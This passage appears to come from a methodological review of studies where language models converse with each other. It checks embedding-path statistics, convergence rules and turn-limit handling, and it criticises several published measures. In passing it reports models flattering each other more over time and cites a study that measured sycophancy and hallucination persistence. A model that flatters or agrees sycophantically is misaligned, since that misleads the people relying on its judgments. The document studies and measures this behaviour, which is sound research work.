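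The file format can matter just as much. If a harness saves the whole history at every turn, the file for a 30-turn conversation contains 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages. Even if the 30 original messages didn't repeat each other, the ratio would be about 46, not far below Trinity Large's.

Something of this kind may have affected the MATS figures. The six mixed-play files have ratios between 3.2 and 3.8, about what ordinary English prose would give. All but one of the self-play files have ratios above 9, including those from models whose conversations were fairly varied. The exception, a Llama 3.3 file, has a ratio of 1.2, which is too low for a normal English conversation, so the file is probably nearly empty or faulty. Another commenter took the low mixed-play ratios as a sign of richer conversations, but such a clean gap could also come from how the two sets of files were put together. Four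 files named after the same OLMo training checkpoint have ratios ranging from 17 to 54, so one ratio per model isn't enough to rank the models.

Most of these problems have simple fixes. Before compressing, a researcher can extract the message text, store each message once, and cut all the conversations to the same number of characters. Compressing each conversation separately also matters, because a combined file shrinks further when different conversations share wording.

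## Tracking conversations as paths through embedding space

Embeddings can show differences of degree that category labels don't capture. Two messages with the same label can differ a lot, and a conversation can drift for ten turns while its label stays the same. An embedding represents each message as a list of numbers, so a conversation becomes a series of points. A researcher can follow these points from the first message to the last and measure how close the conversation ends to others.

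Ko and Geiping built their main analysis on such paths. They concluded that a model's self-play debates move towards "stable endpoint regions" that depend on the model, not the topic. Their tables contain enough numbers to check much of this. Part of the conclusion holds up, but one of the main statistics behind it would have supported it whatever the models had written.

### From messages to paths

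The first step turns each message into an embedding of 384 numbers. These numbers are likely to reflect mostly the subject, since debates about zoos and college fees use different words whoever is writing. Ko and Geiping therefore subtract the average embedding for the topic from each message's embedding, a step they call topic-centring.

Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Let the first stand for the subject and the second for the tone:

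| | Zoos | College fees |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (10, 1) | (−10, 1) |
| Model B | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) |

The topic averages are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Subtracting each topic's average puts model A at (0, 1) and model B at (0, −1) on both topics. This removes the distance of 20 between the topics and leaves only the distance of 2 between the models in tone.

Topic-centring is a sensible way to find a model's style, but it can't show that the model matters more than the topic, because it removes most of the topic's influence before anything is measured. In the example, the topic matters ten times as much as the model, yet the centred numbers don't show its effect at all. To support the claim about topics, Ko and Geiping would need to publish the same statistics without topic-centring.

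Ko and Geiping draw the paths using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They take the first two directions from the self-play debates and plot the conversations on that plane, but they calculate their main statistics from all 384 numbers.

### Why the plots look tidier than the data

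The models' regions, which look well separated on the plane, may be wide and close together in the full space, because the plane leaves out most of the variation within each model. According to the tables, it keeps about 35% of the spread between models (0.1030 out of 0.2947) but only about 4% of the average spread within a model.

The shape of a path can also mislead. A random walk takes every step in a random direction and never settles anywhere. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) describes a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plotted on its own principal components. The plot shows a smooth curve instead of a jagged line. After t of n steps, the position on component k is proportional to

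cos(πkt / n)

The walk therefore goes from one end of the first component's range to the other, covering about 16% of that range in the middle tenth of the walk and only about 2% in the last tenth. It seems to slow down and stop on the plot, although its real steps are as long at the end as in the middle.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of how small models change during training, warns about turning points in plots of this kind. It treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measure, the models' error on unfamiliar data, shows it too. Ko and Geiping's debates last only 20 turns and many share the same axes, so there's no reason to expect an exact cosine. Still, a path that seems to settle on the plane may not be settling in the full space. The length of its steps in the full space would show whether it is.

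### Measuring the regions

Most of the statistics use each model's endpoint on each topic, s(A, k) for model A and topic k. In self-play, Ko and Geiping average the two debaters' endpoints. The centre of a model's region, c(A), is the average of its endpoints over all K = 20 topics.

The within-model spread is the average squared distance from the endpoints to the centre:

W(A) = (1/K) Σₖ |s(A, k) − c(A)|²

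A small W means that the model's debates end in similar places whatever they were about. The F-ratio compares the spread between models with W. If V is the average squared distance from the models' centres to the centre of all the models, then

F(A) = V / W(A)

The contraction ratio compares the spread across topics at the last turn, T, with the spread at turn 1:

CR(A) = σ²(T) / σ²(1)

Here σ²(t) is the spread of the model's messages at turn t across the topics. A ratio below 1 means the debates ended closer together than they began.

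The basin separation score looks for the model's nearest rival. For each other model B, Ko and Geiping take every pair of one endpoint from A and one from B, and average the squared distances. They then divide the smallest of these averages by W(A):

S(A) = min over B of [average |s(A, k) − s(B, j)|²] / W(A)

These are the results in the full space, where V is 0.2947:

| Model | W | F-ratio | Contraction ratio | Basin separation |
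|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0719 | 4.10 | 0.60 | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.1376 | 2.14 | 0.87 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1431 | 2.06 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3001 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 2.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.3123 | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Nemotron | 0.3746 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.3843 | 0.77 | 1.31 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5735 | 0.51 | 2.59 | 1.84 |

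Five of the eight models have an F-ratio below 1, and the spread across topics grew during the debates for the same five, so their debates don't all converge on one narrow region. Ko and Geiping accept this and describe the regions as broad. Claude Opus 4.5 has the widest region, but its debates stopped after 10 turns, so its row isn't quite comparable with the others.

Models can end in different places even when the F-ratio is below 1. Unlike the usual F-test, this ratio doesn't account for the number of points in each group, so 1 isn't a threshold for whether the models differ. The average W in the table is 0.287, nearly the same as V, so about half of the total squared spread among these endpoints lies between models. That is a large share, but topic-centring raises it by removing spread that the topics would otherwise have contributed.

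Averaging the two debaters probably raises the F-ratio further. The last-turn spreads used in the contraction ratio are larger than W for every model, most likely because they are calculated for each debater separately. For Gemini, the last-turn spread is 0.1547 and W is 0.0719. Using the spread in place of W would lower Gemini's F-ratio from 4.1 to about 1.9.

The last statistic is the silhouette score. For each endpoint, let a be its average distance to the other endpoints with the same label, and b its average distance to the endpoints of the nearest other label:

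silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Ko and Geiping computed it on the plane, with the model as the label, and got 0.066. A typical endpoint is therefore only slightly closer to its own model's endpoints than to the nearest other model's. For example, if a is 0.40 and b is 0.43, the silhouette is about 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, even 0.25 is weak. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly shuffling the labels almost never gave a score as high (p < 0.001).

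With the topic as the label, the silhouette is −0.032. Ko and Geiping take the contrast between the two scores as evidence that the endpoints cluster by model rather than by topic. But topic-centring makes that contrast very hard to avoid, because it moves the topics on top of one another and leaves little to keep endpoints on the same topic close together.

### A separation score that is always at least 1

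Ko and Geiping use basin separation to show that every model has its own region, even those with a low F-ratio. They interpret any score above 1 as a sign that the distance to the nearest other model is greater than the model's own spread, and the scores range from 1.50 to 4.08.

Suppose that models A and B each have two endpoints on a line, at −1 and 1. Each model's centre is 0, and W is 1. The four squared distances between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is therefore 2/1 = 2, so the models pass even though their endpoints are identical.

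The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. To get from an endpoint of A to an endpoint of B, one can go from the first endpoint to A's centre, from there to B's centre, and from there to the second endpoint. Squaring the total gives the three squared lengths plus some cross terms, and the cross terms cancel when averaged over all pairs, because the distances from a centre to its own points add up to zero. So

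average |s(A, k) − s(B, j)|² = W(A) + W(B) + |c(A) − c(B)|²

Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + [W(B) + |c(A) − c(B)|²] / W(A)

No part of the second term can be negative, so the score is always at least 1. It equals 1 only if all of the rival's endpoints are at A's centre.

The published tables agree with this. They include a separate score for the formula's second term, which is the average squared distance from the rival's endpoints to A's centre, divided by W(A). In all eight rows for the full space and all eight for the plane, the basin separation equals this score plus 1.

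The formula also gives the distance between the centres, which Ko and Geiping don't report. For Grok 4.1, the nearest rival is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the second term is 0.55. The squared distance between their centres is therefore

0.55 × 0.3123 − 0.0719 ≈ 0.10

Grok's own spread is 0.31, about three times as large. The squared distance between two randomly chosen Grok endpoints averages 2 × 0.3123 ≈ 0.62, while the average between a Grok endpoint and a Gemini endpoint is about 0.48. So Grok's debates end closer to Gemini's, on average, than to one another. The natural threshold is therefore about 2. Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5 all fall below it, and GPT-4o mini, at 2.05, is roughly at the threshold.

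This doesn't prove that the regions overlap, because W sums the spread over every direction, while the gap between two centres lies along only one. If Grok's spread of 0.31 were shared evenly among 19 directions (the most that 20 endpoints can fill), the standard deviation along each would be about 0.13. The gap between the centres, √0.10 ≈ 0.32, would be about two and a half standard deviations, enough to tell most of the endpoints apart.

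The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. Two models with the same true centre would still have slightly different averages over 20 topics. For Grok and Gemini, the expected squared gap would be about (0.3123 + 0.0719) / 19 ≈ 0.02, and the actual squared gap is five times that. The same calculation for each of the other models and its nearest neighbour gives squared gaps 5 to 16 times as large as chance would produce. So the evidence still supports a difference in where the models' debates end on average, which is a weaker claim than eight separate basins.

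A more direct test would leave out one topic at a time, compute each model's centre from the other 19, and assign each left-out endpoint to the nearest centre. With eight models, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy of 90% would show that the regions are distinct, and 30% would show that they mostly overlap.

The way the nearest rival is chosen is a problem for comparing model families, because the sum includes the rival's spread, W(B), and so favours compact rivals. Gemini has by far the smallest spread and is the nearest rival of all seven other models. The average squared distance from Claude Haiku 4.5's centre to Gemini's endpoints is 0.39. Claude Opus 4.5's spread alone is 0.57, so Gemini would still count as nearer to Haiku even if the two Claude models had the same centre. On the plane, where spreads are much smaller, the two Claude models are each other's nearest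 rivals. A table of distances between all the centres would show whether models from the same company end close together.

### The first turn and the first reply

The contraction ratio depends on what turn 1 contains. Six of the eight models have identical spreads at turn 1, both in the full space and on the plane, so their turn 1 is most likely the opening text that Ko and Geiping wrote for each topic.

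If so, the ratio compares a model's last messages with 20 texts it didn't write. The one opening text in the paper mentions the topic, gives a point on each side and asks for the reader's thoughts. If the other 19 follow the same pattern, a ratio above 1 may only mean that free replies vary more than texts written to a pattern. In that case, the growing spread of Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano doesn't show that their own messages moved apart. The low ratios of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 also don't show that their own messages moved together, since their first replies may already have been as similar as their last ones.

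A shared opening also starts all the models at the same point on each topic. Suppose two models write in fixed styles that are always 0.3 apart. At turn 1 the distance between them is 0, because both have the same text. From turn 2 through turn 20 it is 0.3. On a plot, the paths start at the same point and end in different regions, although neither model's style changed during the conversation.

Models may well have fixed styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a single reply to an ordinary prompt. It chose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For chat models, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the replies, so the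 differences go beyond word choice.

Those models' replies were easy to tell apart even though none of the models had been talking to another model. But the classifier learned from 10,000 texts per model, so it could use cues that hardly affect the distance between two ready-made embeddings. We therefore can't infer from the 97.1% how large V would be at the first reply in Ko and Geiping's debates.

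They could find out by computing V and W for each model's first real reply and again for its last message. If both stay the same, the models simply have different styles. If V grows, the models move apart as they talk. If W falls, debates on different topics move closer together, which meets the first test for an attractor.

Their trait scores give a partial answer. The average flattery scores of six models range from 0.336 to 0.404 in the first three turns, and from 0.145 (Grok 4.1) to 0.540 (Gemini) in the last three. The early scores may include the shared opening text, which would make the models look more alike than they are. But if one of the three early turns is the same for every model, excluding it would widen the early range by only half, from about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with a late range of about 0.40. The models do move apart, at least in how much they praise each other, and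 a constant style can't explain that.

Ko and Geiping also tested neutral roles and repeated some runs. These checks make it less likely that the separation comes from the debating roles or from chance in single runs, but they don't show whether it comes from a constant style.

### A second embedding model

Distances between embeddings depend on the model that produces them. One model might place two polite messages close together because their tone is similar, while another might place them far apart because their topics differ. Ko and Geiping therefore repeated the analysis with all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per text.

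They report that the broad arrangement of the models stayed the same. The figures they publish for the second embedding model are for mixed-play, and measure how much closer two models end when they debate each other than when each debates itself. The pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ranks first with both embedding models, at 68.0% and 70.4%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini rank last with both, at −1.3% and −13.4%, where a negative figure means they ended farther apart than when each debated itself. The same eight of the 17 pairs rank in the top eight with both. The average over all pairs is 23.6% with the first embedding model and about 26.5% with the second.

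So the ranking of the pairs doesn't depend much on the choice between these two embedding models. For self-play, there are no matching figures for W, the F-ratio or the silhouette, and the evidence is that the plots look similar. Using a second embedding model also doesn't fix the separation score, which is at least 1 with any embedding.

Both embedding models may also miss the same things. The second model's Hugging Face page, *all mpnet base v2*, gives a default limit of 384 word pieces, or very roughly 300 words, and the software ignores any text past that limit. (This limit is unrelated to the 384 numbers in the first embedding.) If a debater writes 600 words, the endpoint may represent only the first half of its last message. That would give opening phrases such as "Thank you for your kind words" more weight than the argument that follows.

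Ko and Geiping don't name their first embedding model, so its input limit is unknown. A model's limit can also change between versions of the software. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001, a user of a different embedding model, noticed that the documentation gave a limit of 256 word pieces while the component that splits up the text accepted 512. A researcher can avoid the problem by embedding a long message in pieces and averaging the results, or can at least report how many messages exceeded the limit.

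### Other ways to follow a path

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) tracks conversations without topic-centring or a plane. It follows two models from turn 1 to turn 25 and measures the cosine distance between each message and the one before it. In most of the conversations that collapsed, this distance dropped sharply and stayed low. Measures based on shared words also showed signs of convergence in many conversations, but cosine distance gave the clearest signal.

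A low distance between neighbouring messages shows that a conversation is staying in a small region of embedding space, but not whether other conversations end up in the same region. If one pair of models repeats a line about chess and another pair repeats a recipe, the distance is 0 in both conversations, even though their topics are unrelated.

Kong and colleagues answer these questions separately. They combine everything the three models write in 10 rounds into one text and embed it. Its distance from the run's first 10 rounds shows how far the conversation has travelled, and its distance from the previous 10 rounds shows how fast the conversation is still moving. Its distance from the same rounds in other runs shows whether independent conversations end up alike. The comparison starts from the models' own messages, so a shared opening text can't create a common origin. They also ran a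 blinded evaluation of 200 pairs of texts to see whether the distances track differences in meaning, a check that a second embedding model can't replace.

Ko and Geiping's data suggest that speed matters for their debates too. In several cases the similarity between a model's consecutive messages stays flat or falls, and the conversations keep moving away from the opening topic. Some of the paths were therefore probably still moving when the debates reached the turn limit, and might have ended somewhere else after a few more turns.

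## Deciding when a conversation has converged

If a conversation is still changing at the turn limit, its endpoint is unknown. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding when a conversation has converged. The same rule lets them count the turns to convergence and compare how quickly different models converge. Researchers have looked for neighbouring messages that barely differ, a run of messages that stays within a small region, a label that rarely changes, or a distance from the start that stops growing. These signs can give different answers for the same transcript.

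### A threshold and a window

The simplest rule uses the distance between each message and the one before it. If e(t) is the embedding of message t, that distance is

d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t − 1))

The conversation converges at the first message t for which d(t), d(t + 1), …, d(t + w − 1) are all below a threshold θ. The window w prevents one accidental resemblance from counting as convergence.

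Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, used this rule with a window of three. They connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, and ran 50 conversations, each from a different opening sentence. Each conversation lasted 25 turns, with one message from each model per turn, for a total of 50 messages. One conversation opened with a remark about train stations at night and became a list of errands, starting with "I like to go to the local grocery store". When they read the transcripts, they found that 35 of the 50 conversations had fallen into repetition.

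They also tried the rule with Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of words A and B in two messages:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Thank you, dear friend" and "Thank you, kind friend" together contain five different words and share three, so their Jaccard distance is 0.4. Like ROUGE-L, Jaccard distance misses repetition in new wording, so a conversation in which two models keep rewording their thanks would count as converged under the cosine rule but never under the Jaccard rule.

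Maiti and colleagues chose their thresholds by comparing the rule's results with conversations they had labelled by hand. They don't publish the thresholds, so nobody can apply exactly the same rule to other models. They also don't say how often the rule agrees with the labels.

The set-up may also explain much of the 70% convergence rate. Each model received only its partner's last message, which had at most 50 tokens. Once a model copies that message, its partner receives almost the same input as before, so the repetition easily continues. In a harness that provides the full history, a model's input at least includes evidence of the repetition, such as its own earlier goodbyes.

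### Staying within a small region

Small distances between consecutive messages don't guarantee that a conversation has converged. Suppose each message's embedding is rotated 5 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction. Then d(t) is 1 − cos 5°, or about 0.004, which is below almost any threshold. After 18 steps, the embedding is 90 degrees from where it began, at a distance of 1.

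Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, therefore adds a limit on how widely a group of messages can spread. For a group E whose average direction is a,

Dispersion(E) = max over e in E of [1 − s(e, a)]

Here s is cosine similarity, rescaled to match how people rate the similarity of sentences. A stretch of messages forms a cluster if s is at least 0.8 between neighbouring messages and the dispersion stays below a limit, ρ. The rule allows up to two violations in a row.

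Tacheny tested this on one small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, which rewrote its own output 50 times. Both runs started from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one run, Tacheny prompted the model to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping the meaning. The sentence kept changing, but the final version was still about music as a unifying force, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the other, Tacheny prompted the model to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Similarity between consecutive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed.

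The measure clearly separates the two loops. But the experiment used only one run per prompt, and the prompts practically dictated the outcome, so it provides little evidence about where a model ends up when it isn't told to keep or reverse its meaning.

Whether and when the rewriting run converged depends on the choice of ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the whole run is one cluster, so it had converged from the start. With ρ at 0.2, there are two clusters, and the run enters the second at step 21. With ρ at 0.1, there are five, and the last one ends at step 47, three steps before the run does, so strictly speaking the run never converged.

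The rewriting stayed in a small region, but there isn't good evidence that the region shrank. Tacheny reports that dispersion falls steadily as the rewriting goes on, and at the middle setting it does fall, from 0.177 in the first cluster to 0.150 in the second. At the strictest setting, however, the values for the five clusters are 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, so the last two clusters are the widest.

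### Staying in a labelled state

If a researcher has already labelled the messages, another option is to ask how likely a conversation is to keep its label from one message to the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, do this with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each answer either shows a behaviour (+) or doesn't (−). P(+ | +) is the share of answers showing the behaviour among those that follow another answer showing it. Their summary measure is the trace:

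Tr = P(+ | +) + P(− | −)

The trace is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, above 1 if states tend to persist, and below 1 if they tend to alternate.

Simhi and colleagues gave three open-weight models series of related questions, rather than having models talk to each other, and recorded hallucinations (made-up or wrong answers), refusals and sycophancy. Their results show why a high probability of staying in a state can mislead. On one set of trivia-style questions, the models hallucinated 74% of the time after a hallucinated answer and 62% of the time after a correct one. These probabilities imply that the models hallucinate on about 70% of the questions overall, so the previous answer matters only a little, and the trace is just 1.13.

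Refusals behave differently. On a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous request and only 33% after answering it, which gives the transition matrix a trace of 1.57. Some of that persistence may come from the requests, since neighbouring ones were similar and a model might have refused both anyway. This problem wouldn't arise in a free conversation between two models, which has no outside list of questions.

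Researchers who observe only 30 turns of a conversation could easily mistake a temporary phase for a permanent state. For example, if a spiritual phase has a 95% chance of continuing at each turn, it lasts 20 turns on average, and only about 36% of such phases continue for another 20 turns.

### A plateau over 1,000 rounds

Kong and colleagues have run the longest of these experiments. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the three-way conversations last 1,000 rounds, with three runs each for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, or 15 in all. The plateau appears in the distance of each 10-round block from the first:

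D(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(1))

This distance rises early and then levels off. Over the last 500 rounds it averages 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220), with a trend of 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noisy data could hide a real trend, but the estimated change remaining up to the end of the runs was only 0.010.

Meanwhile, the vocabulary keeps growing. By round 500, an average run has used 3,572 different words. Any long text keeps adding new words, so Kong and colleagues calculated how many different words would appear if they drew words at random with the same frequencies, and got 3,382 by round 500. In the last 200 rounds, the models still introduce 0.70 new words per 100, twice the random rate of 0.35. Someone who only counted words would conclude that the conversations were still exploring new ideas.

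The embedding distances seem to track meaning. In the blinded evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to give lower similarity ratings to pairs with larger distances, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 respectively. No people rated the pairs.

Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern "semantic collapse", but how large the collapse looks depends on the measure. Using a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together, they estimated that the effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. They also sampled ten snippets at a time and estimated how many were effectively different. That number fell only from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third.

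### Attractor or limited wandering

A plateau in a conversation's distance from its start shows how far away the conversation is but not where it is, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the conversation has converged. If an ant wanders at random in a closed room, its distance from its starting point also rises and then levels off because of the walls, even though nothing is pulling the ant toward a particular spot.

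The distance from the first block can plateau even if the conversation never moves. Suppose every block's embedding has a part that is the same in all blocks, which accounts for 81% of its squared length, and a random part unrelated to that of any other block. Any two blocks are then about 0.19 apart, so the distance from the first block is already level at the second. To rule this out, a researcher can compare the distance from the first block with the distance between neighbouring blocks. The two are about equal in this example, but in a conversation that has moved and then settled, neighbours are much closer to each other than to the first block.

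The conversations run by Kong and colleagues slowed down rather than just scattering in this way. The difference in topics between neighbouring blocks fell from 0.165 in the early rounds to 0.103 in the late ones, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of topics. But the first block already contains 30 to 90 messages, and Claude Opus 4 got from philosophy to cosmic unity within 30 turns. If these models made a comparable shift, it could have been over before the first block ended. The small distance of 0.192 may mean that the models hardly moved, or that they had already converged when the measurement began.

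Separate runs also may not end up in the same place. When Kong and colleagues grouped each model's blocks by similarity, many runs stayed in one group for long stretches. A block's group depended more on which run it came from than on how late it came in the conversation, and the runs did not all reach the same final group. However, the groups' centres were close together, at an average distance of 0.162.

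The experiment is strong evidence that conversations stay in a region once they are in it, even though Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention to widen their range. It is much weaker evidence that conversations with different starts end up in the same region, so "limited wandering" is a safer description of the result than "attractor".

### Comparison with people on Reddit

A plateau might also be normal in any long discussion, including one between people. Kong and colleagues checked this using 2,000 Reddit threads from January to May 2026. They measured how far each comment was from the first comment in its thread, and did the same for messages from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4.

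| Distance from the first message | Second message | 92nd message |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Models | 0.283 | 0.458 |
| Gap | 0.407 | 0.290 |

The Reddit curve is flatter than the models' curve. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show an attractor, or Reddit threads would have one too. The curves also differ in level, because the models stay closer to their first message.

The gap is also largest at the second message, when the models have hardly had time to influence each other, and it shrinks later. The models seem to start out less varied than people, and the comparison doesn't show that they gradually get stuck while people move on.

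Some of the gap comes from message length. Adjusting for length reduces the average gap from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25, depending on the method. Reddit threads also have many contributors, who often answer the original post and ignore one another.

A second, fairer comparison deals with some of these problems, though it covers only six questions. Kong and colleagues gave the models questions from the AskReddit forum and compared equal amounts of text from the models and from people, cut into pieces of equal length. The models ranged less widely than people, with an average distance from the first piece of 0.367 compared with 0.507. The difference went the same way for all six questions, and adjusting for the number of contributors only reduced it from 0.140 to 0.126.

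These distances are not comparable to the 0.192 from the main experiment, because averaging over the dozens of messages in a 10-round block smooths out their differences and makes the distances smaller.

### Predicting the plateau early

Runs of 1,000 rounds are expensive, so it would help to know early where a conversation will level off. Kong and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each run:

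D(t) = L × [1 − exp(−g(t − 1))]

L is the level at which the curve flattens, and g sets how quickly it gets there. For this analysis they embedded single rounds, not blocks of 10. They then used the curve to predict the average distance over rounds 951 to 1,000. The predictions were off by 0.060 on average, and their correlation with the real values was 0.69.

The early rounds help predict where a run ends, but the predictions are more accurate for some models than others. The average error was 0.034 for Phi-4 and 0.102 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and all three Terra runs ended farther from their start than the curve predicted. Kong and colleagues don't compare the curve with a simpler guess, such as the average distance over rounds 41 to 50, so it's unclear how much the formula contributes. Fifty rounds of their simulation also contain 150 to 450 messages, so the result doesn't show whether a 30-turn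 conversation between two models is long enough.

### Loops of two messages

Suppose two models alternate forever between "Thank you, dear friend" and "Sort the list before you search it", which were at distance 1 in the earlier example. The conversation is stuck, but d(t) is 1 at every turn, so the threshold-and-window rule never detects convergence. Tacheny's rule also fails here because it requires neighbouring turns to be similar. It would class this loop as endless exploration, although his framework has a separate category for oscillation.

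The remedy is to compare messages two turns apart:

d₂(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t − 2))

In this loop, d₂ is 0 from the third message onwards.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that such cycles are common when a model keeps paraphrasing its own text. Over 15 rounds, each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o mini, for example, went back and forth between calling a Senate rule a "safeguard" and a "protection", with matching changes in the rest of the sentence. They score the strength of the cycle over M versions as

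τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2)

Here d is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The cycle continued when four different models took turns and when the wording of the instruction changed at random.

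A high τ doesn't prove there is a cycle, because a model that repeats one sentence forever also scores 1. There is a two-step cycle only if messages two steps apart are close and adjacent messages are farther apart. Wang and colleagues show that both conditions hold by comparing every version with every other.

Their results may not carry over directly to conversations. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, which limits how much the text can change, and at each step they kept the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness. But the check takes little compute and works on any transcript.

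When two models take turns, d₂ compares each message with the same model's previous one. This is especially useful in mixed-play, where neighbouring messages may stay far apart just because the two models write differently. But d₂ can be low throughout if each model has a strong style, so it needs a separate threshold. With three models, a loop may take three or more steps, and the same comparison works at longer gaps.

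These four invented conversations show how the signs can disagree:

| Conversation | Neighbours close | Distance from start level | Small dispersion | Close two turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same message every turn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two unrelated messages in alternation | No | Yes, if averaged over both | No | Yes |
| Slow, steady drift to a new subject | Yes | No | No | Yes |
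| A new, unrelated subject every turn | No | Yes | No | No |

The last conversation never settles, but its distance from the start is always about 1, so it has a perfect plateau.

### Conversations that don't converge in time

Suppose a researcher runs ten conversations of 30 turns each. Six converge, at turns 8, 11, 12, 15, 19 and 26, and four haven't converged by turn 30. The median of the six is 13.5, but reporting this as the median number of turns to convergence would be misleading, because it leaves out the four slowest conversations.

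The researcher knows only that those four would have converged after turn 30, if ever. That is enough to find the turn by which half of all ten had converged, which is 19. (Averaging the fifth and sixth values, as was done to get 13.5, would give 22.5.) The mean for the six is about 15. Counting the other four as 30 gives a mean of 21.1 for all ten, but this is only a lower limit.

Leaving out the unfinished conversations also makes the result depend on the turn limit. With a limit of 20 turns, five of the ten conversations would have converged, at a median of 12 turns. Raising the limit to 30 increases the median to 13.5, although the models behave the same way. Under both limits, half of all ten conversations had converged by turn 19.

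If fewer than half of the conversations converge, there is no median convergence time to report, but the researcher can still say, for example, that 30% had converged by turn 30. Maiti and colleagues report that 35 of 50 conversations converged within 25 turns and that the starting points varied widely. Since more than half converged, they could have given a median for all 50.

Some conversations stop early for reasons that have nothing to do with the models, such as a provider error at turn 10. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study, handles such cases. At each turn where conversations converge, it multiplies the share still unconverged by

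1 − (number converging at this turn) / (number still running and unconverged just before it)

If one of the four unfinished conversations had failed at turn 10, it would count as unconverged up to that turn and be excluded afterwards. The share still unconverged would then fall to 0.9 at turn 8, 0.79 at turn 11, 0.68 at turn 12, 0.56 at turn 15 and 0.45 at turn 19. The median would still be turn 19.

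This only works if the conversations that stop early are otherwise like the rest. That is unlikely when a model chooses to leave, because it may leave precisely when the conversation has reached a natural end. Conversations that end this way therefore need their own category, alongside "converged" and "still going at the limit".

### Choosing the threshold and window

A loose threshold with a short window produces false positives. Suppose that in a conversation that never settles, each distance between consecutive messages has a 20% chance of being below the threshold, independently of the others. In 30 messages, the chance of a run of three low distances is about 16%. For a run of five, it is less than 1%. In real conversations the distances aren't independent, since a few similar messages often come together, so the false positive rate would probably be higher.

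A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any model look fast or slow to converge. It is better to choose the threshold and window on a small set of trial conversations and write them down before applying them to new conversations. For instance, the threshold could be the distance below which only 5% of message pairs fall when the two messages come from different trial conversations of the same model.

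The rule should also specify which turn counts as the turn of convergence. With a window of three, the first low distance comes two messages before the rule can confirm it. The rule should also settle whether a conversation that meets it at turn 9 but diverges at turn 15 counts as converged. Requiring the distances to stay low until the end excludes that conversation, but it can also exclude one that did converge and has a single odd message near the end. Allowing one or two exceptions, as Tacheny does, is therefore reasonable.

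Even a threshold chosen in advance is somewhat arbitrary, so reporting results for several is more useful than reporting them for one. A study could use thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with windows of three and five, and compare both neighbouring messages and messages two turns apart. If one model converges sooner than another under nearly all of these settings, the difference is probably real. If the order changes with the threshold, the results don't show which model converges faster.

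## Testing other prompts, repeat runs and settings

If five conversations end the same way, the cause could be the model, the wording of the opening prompts or some other part of the set-up. Researchers can find out by changing one of these at a time and checking whether the ending stays the same. They also need repeat runs, because two runs from the same prompt can end differently by chance.

### Separating prompts from chance

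One run per prompt can't show whether conversations end differently because of their prompts or by chance. Suppose a researcher runs five opening prompts once each, and three of the conversations end in farewells. Three of the prompts might always lead to farewells and the other two never, or every prompt might lead to farewells 60% of the time. With four runs of each prompt, the first possibility would give farewell counts of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the second something like 3, 2, 3, 1 and 3.

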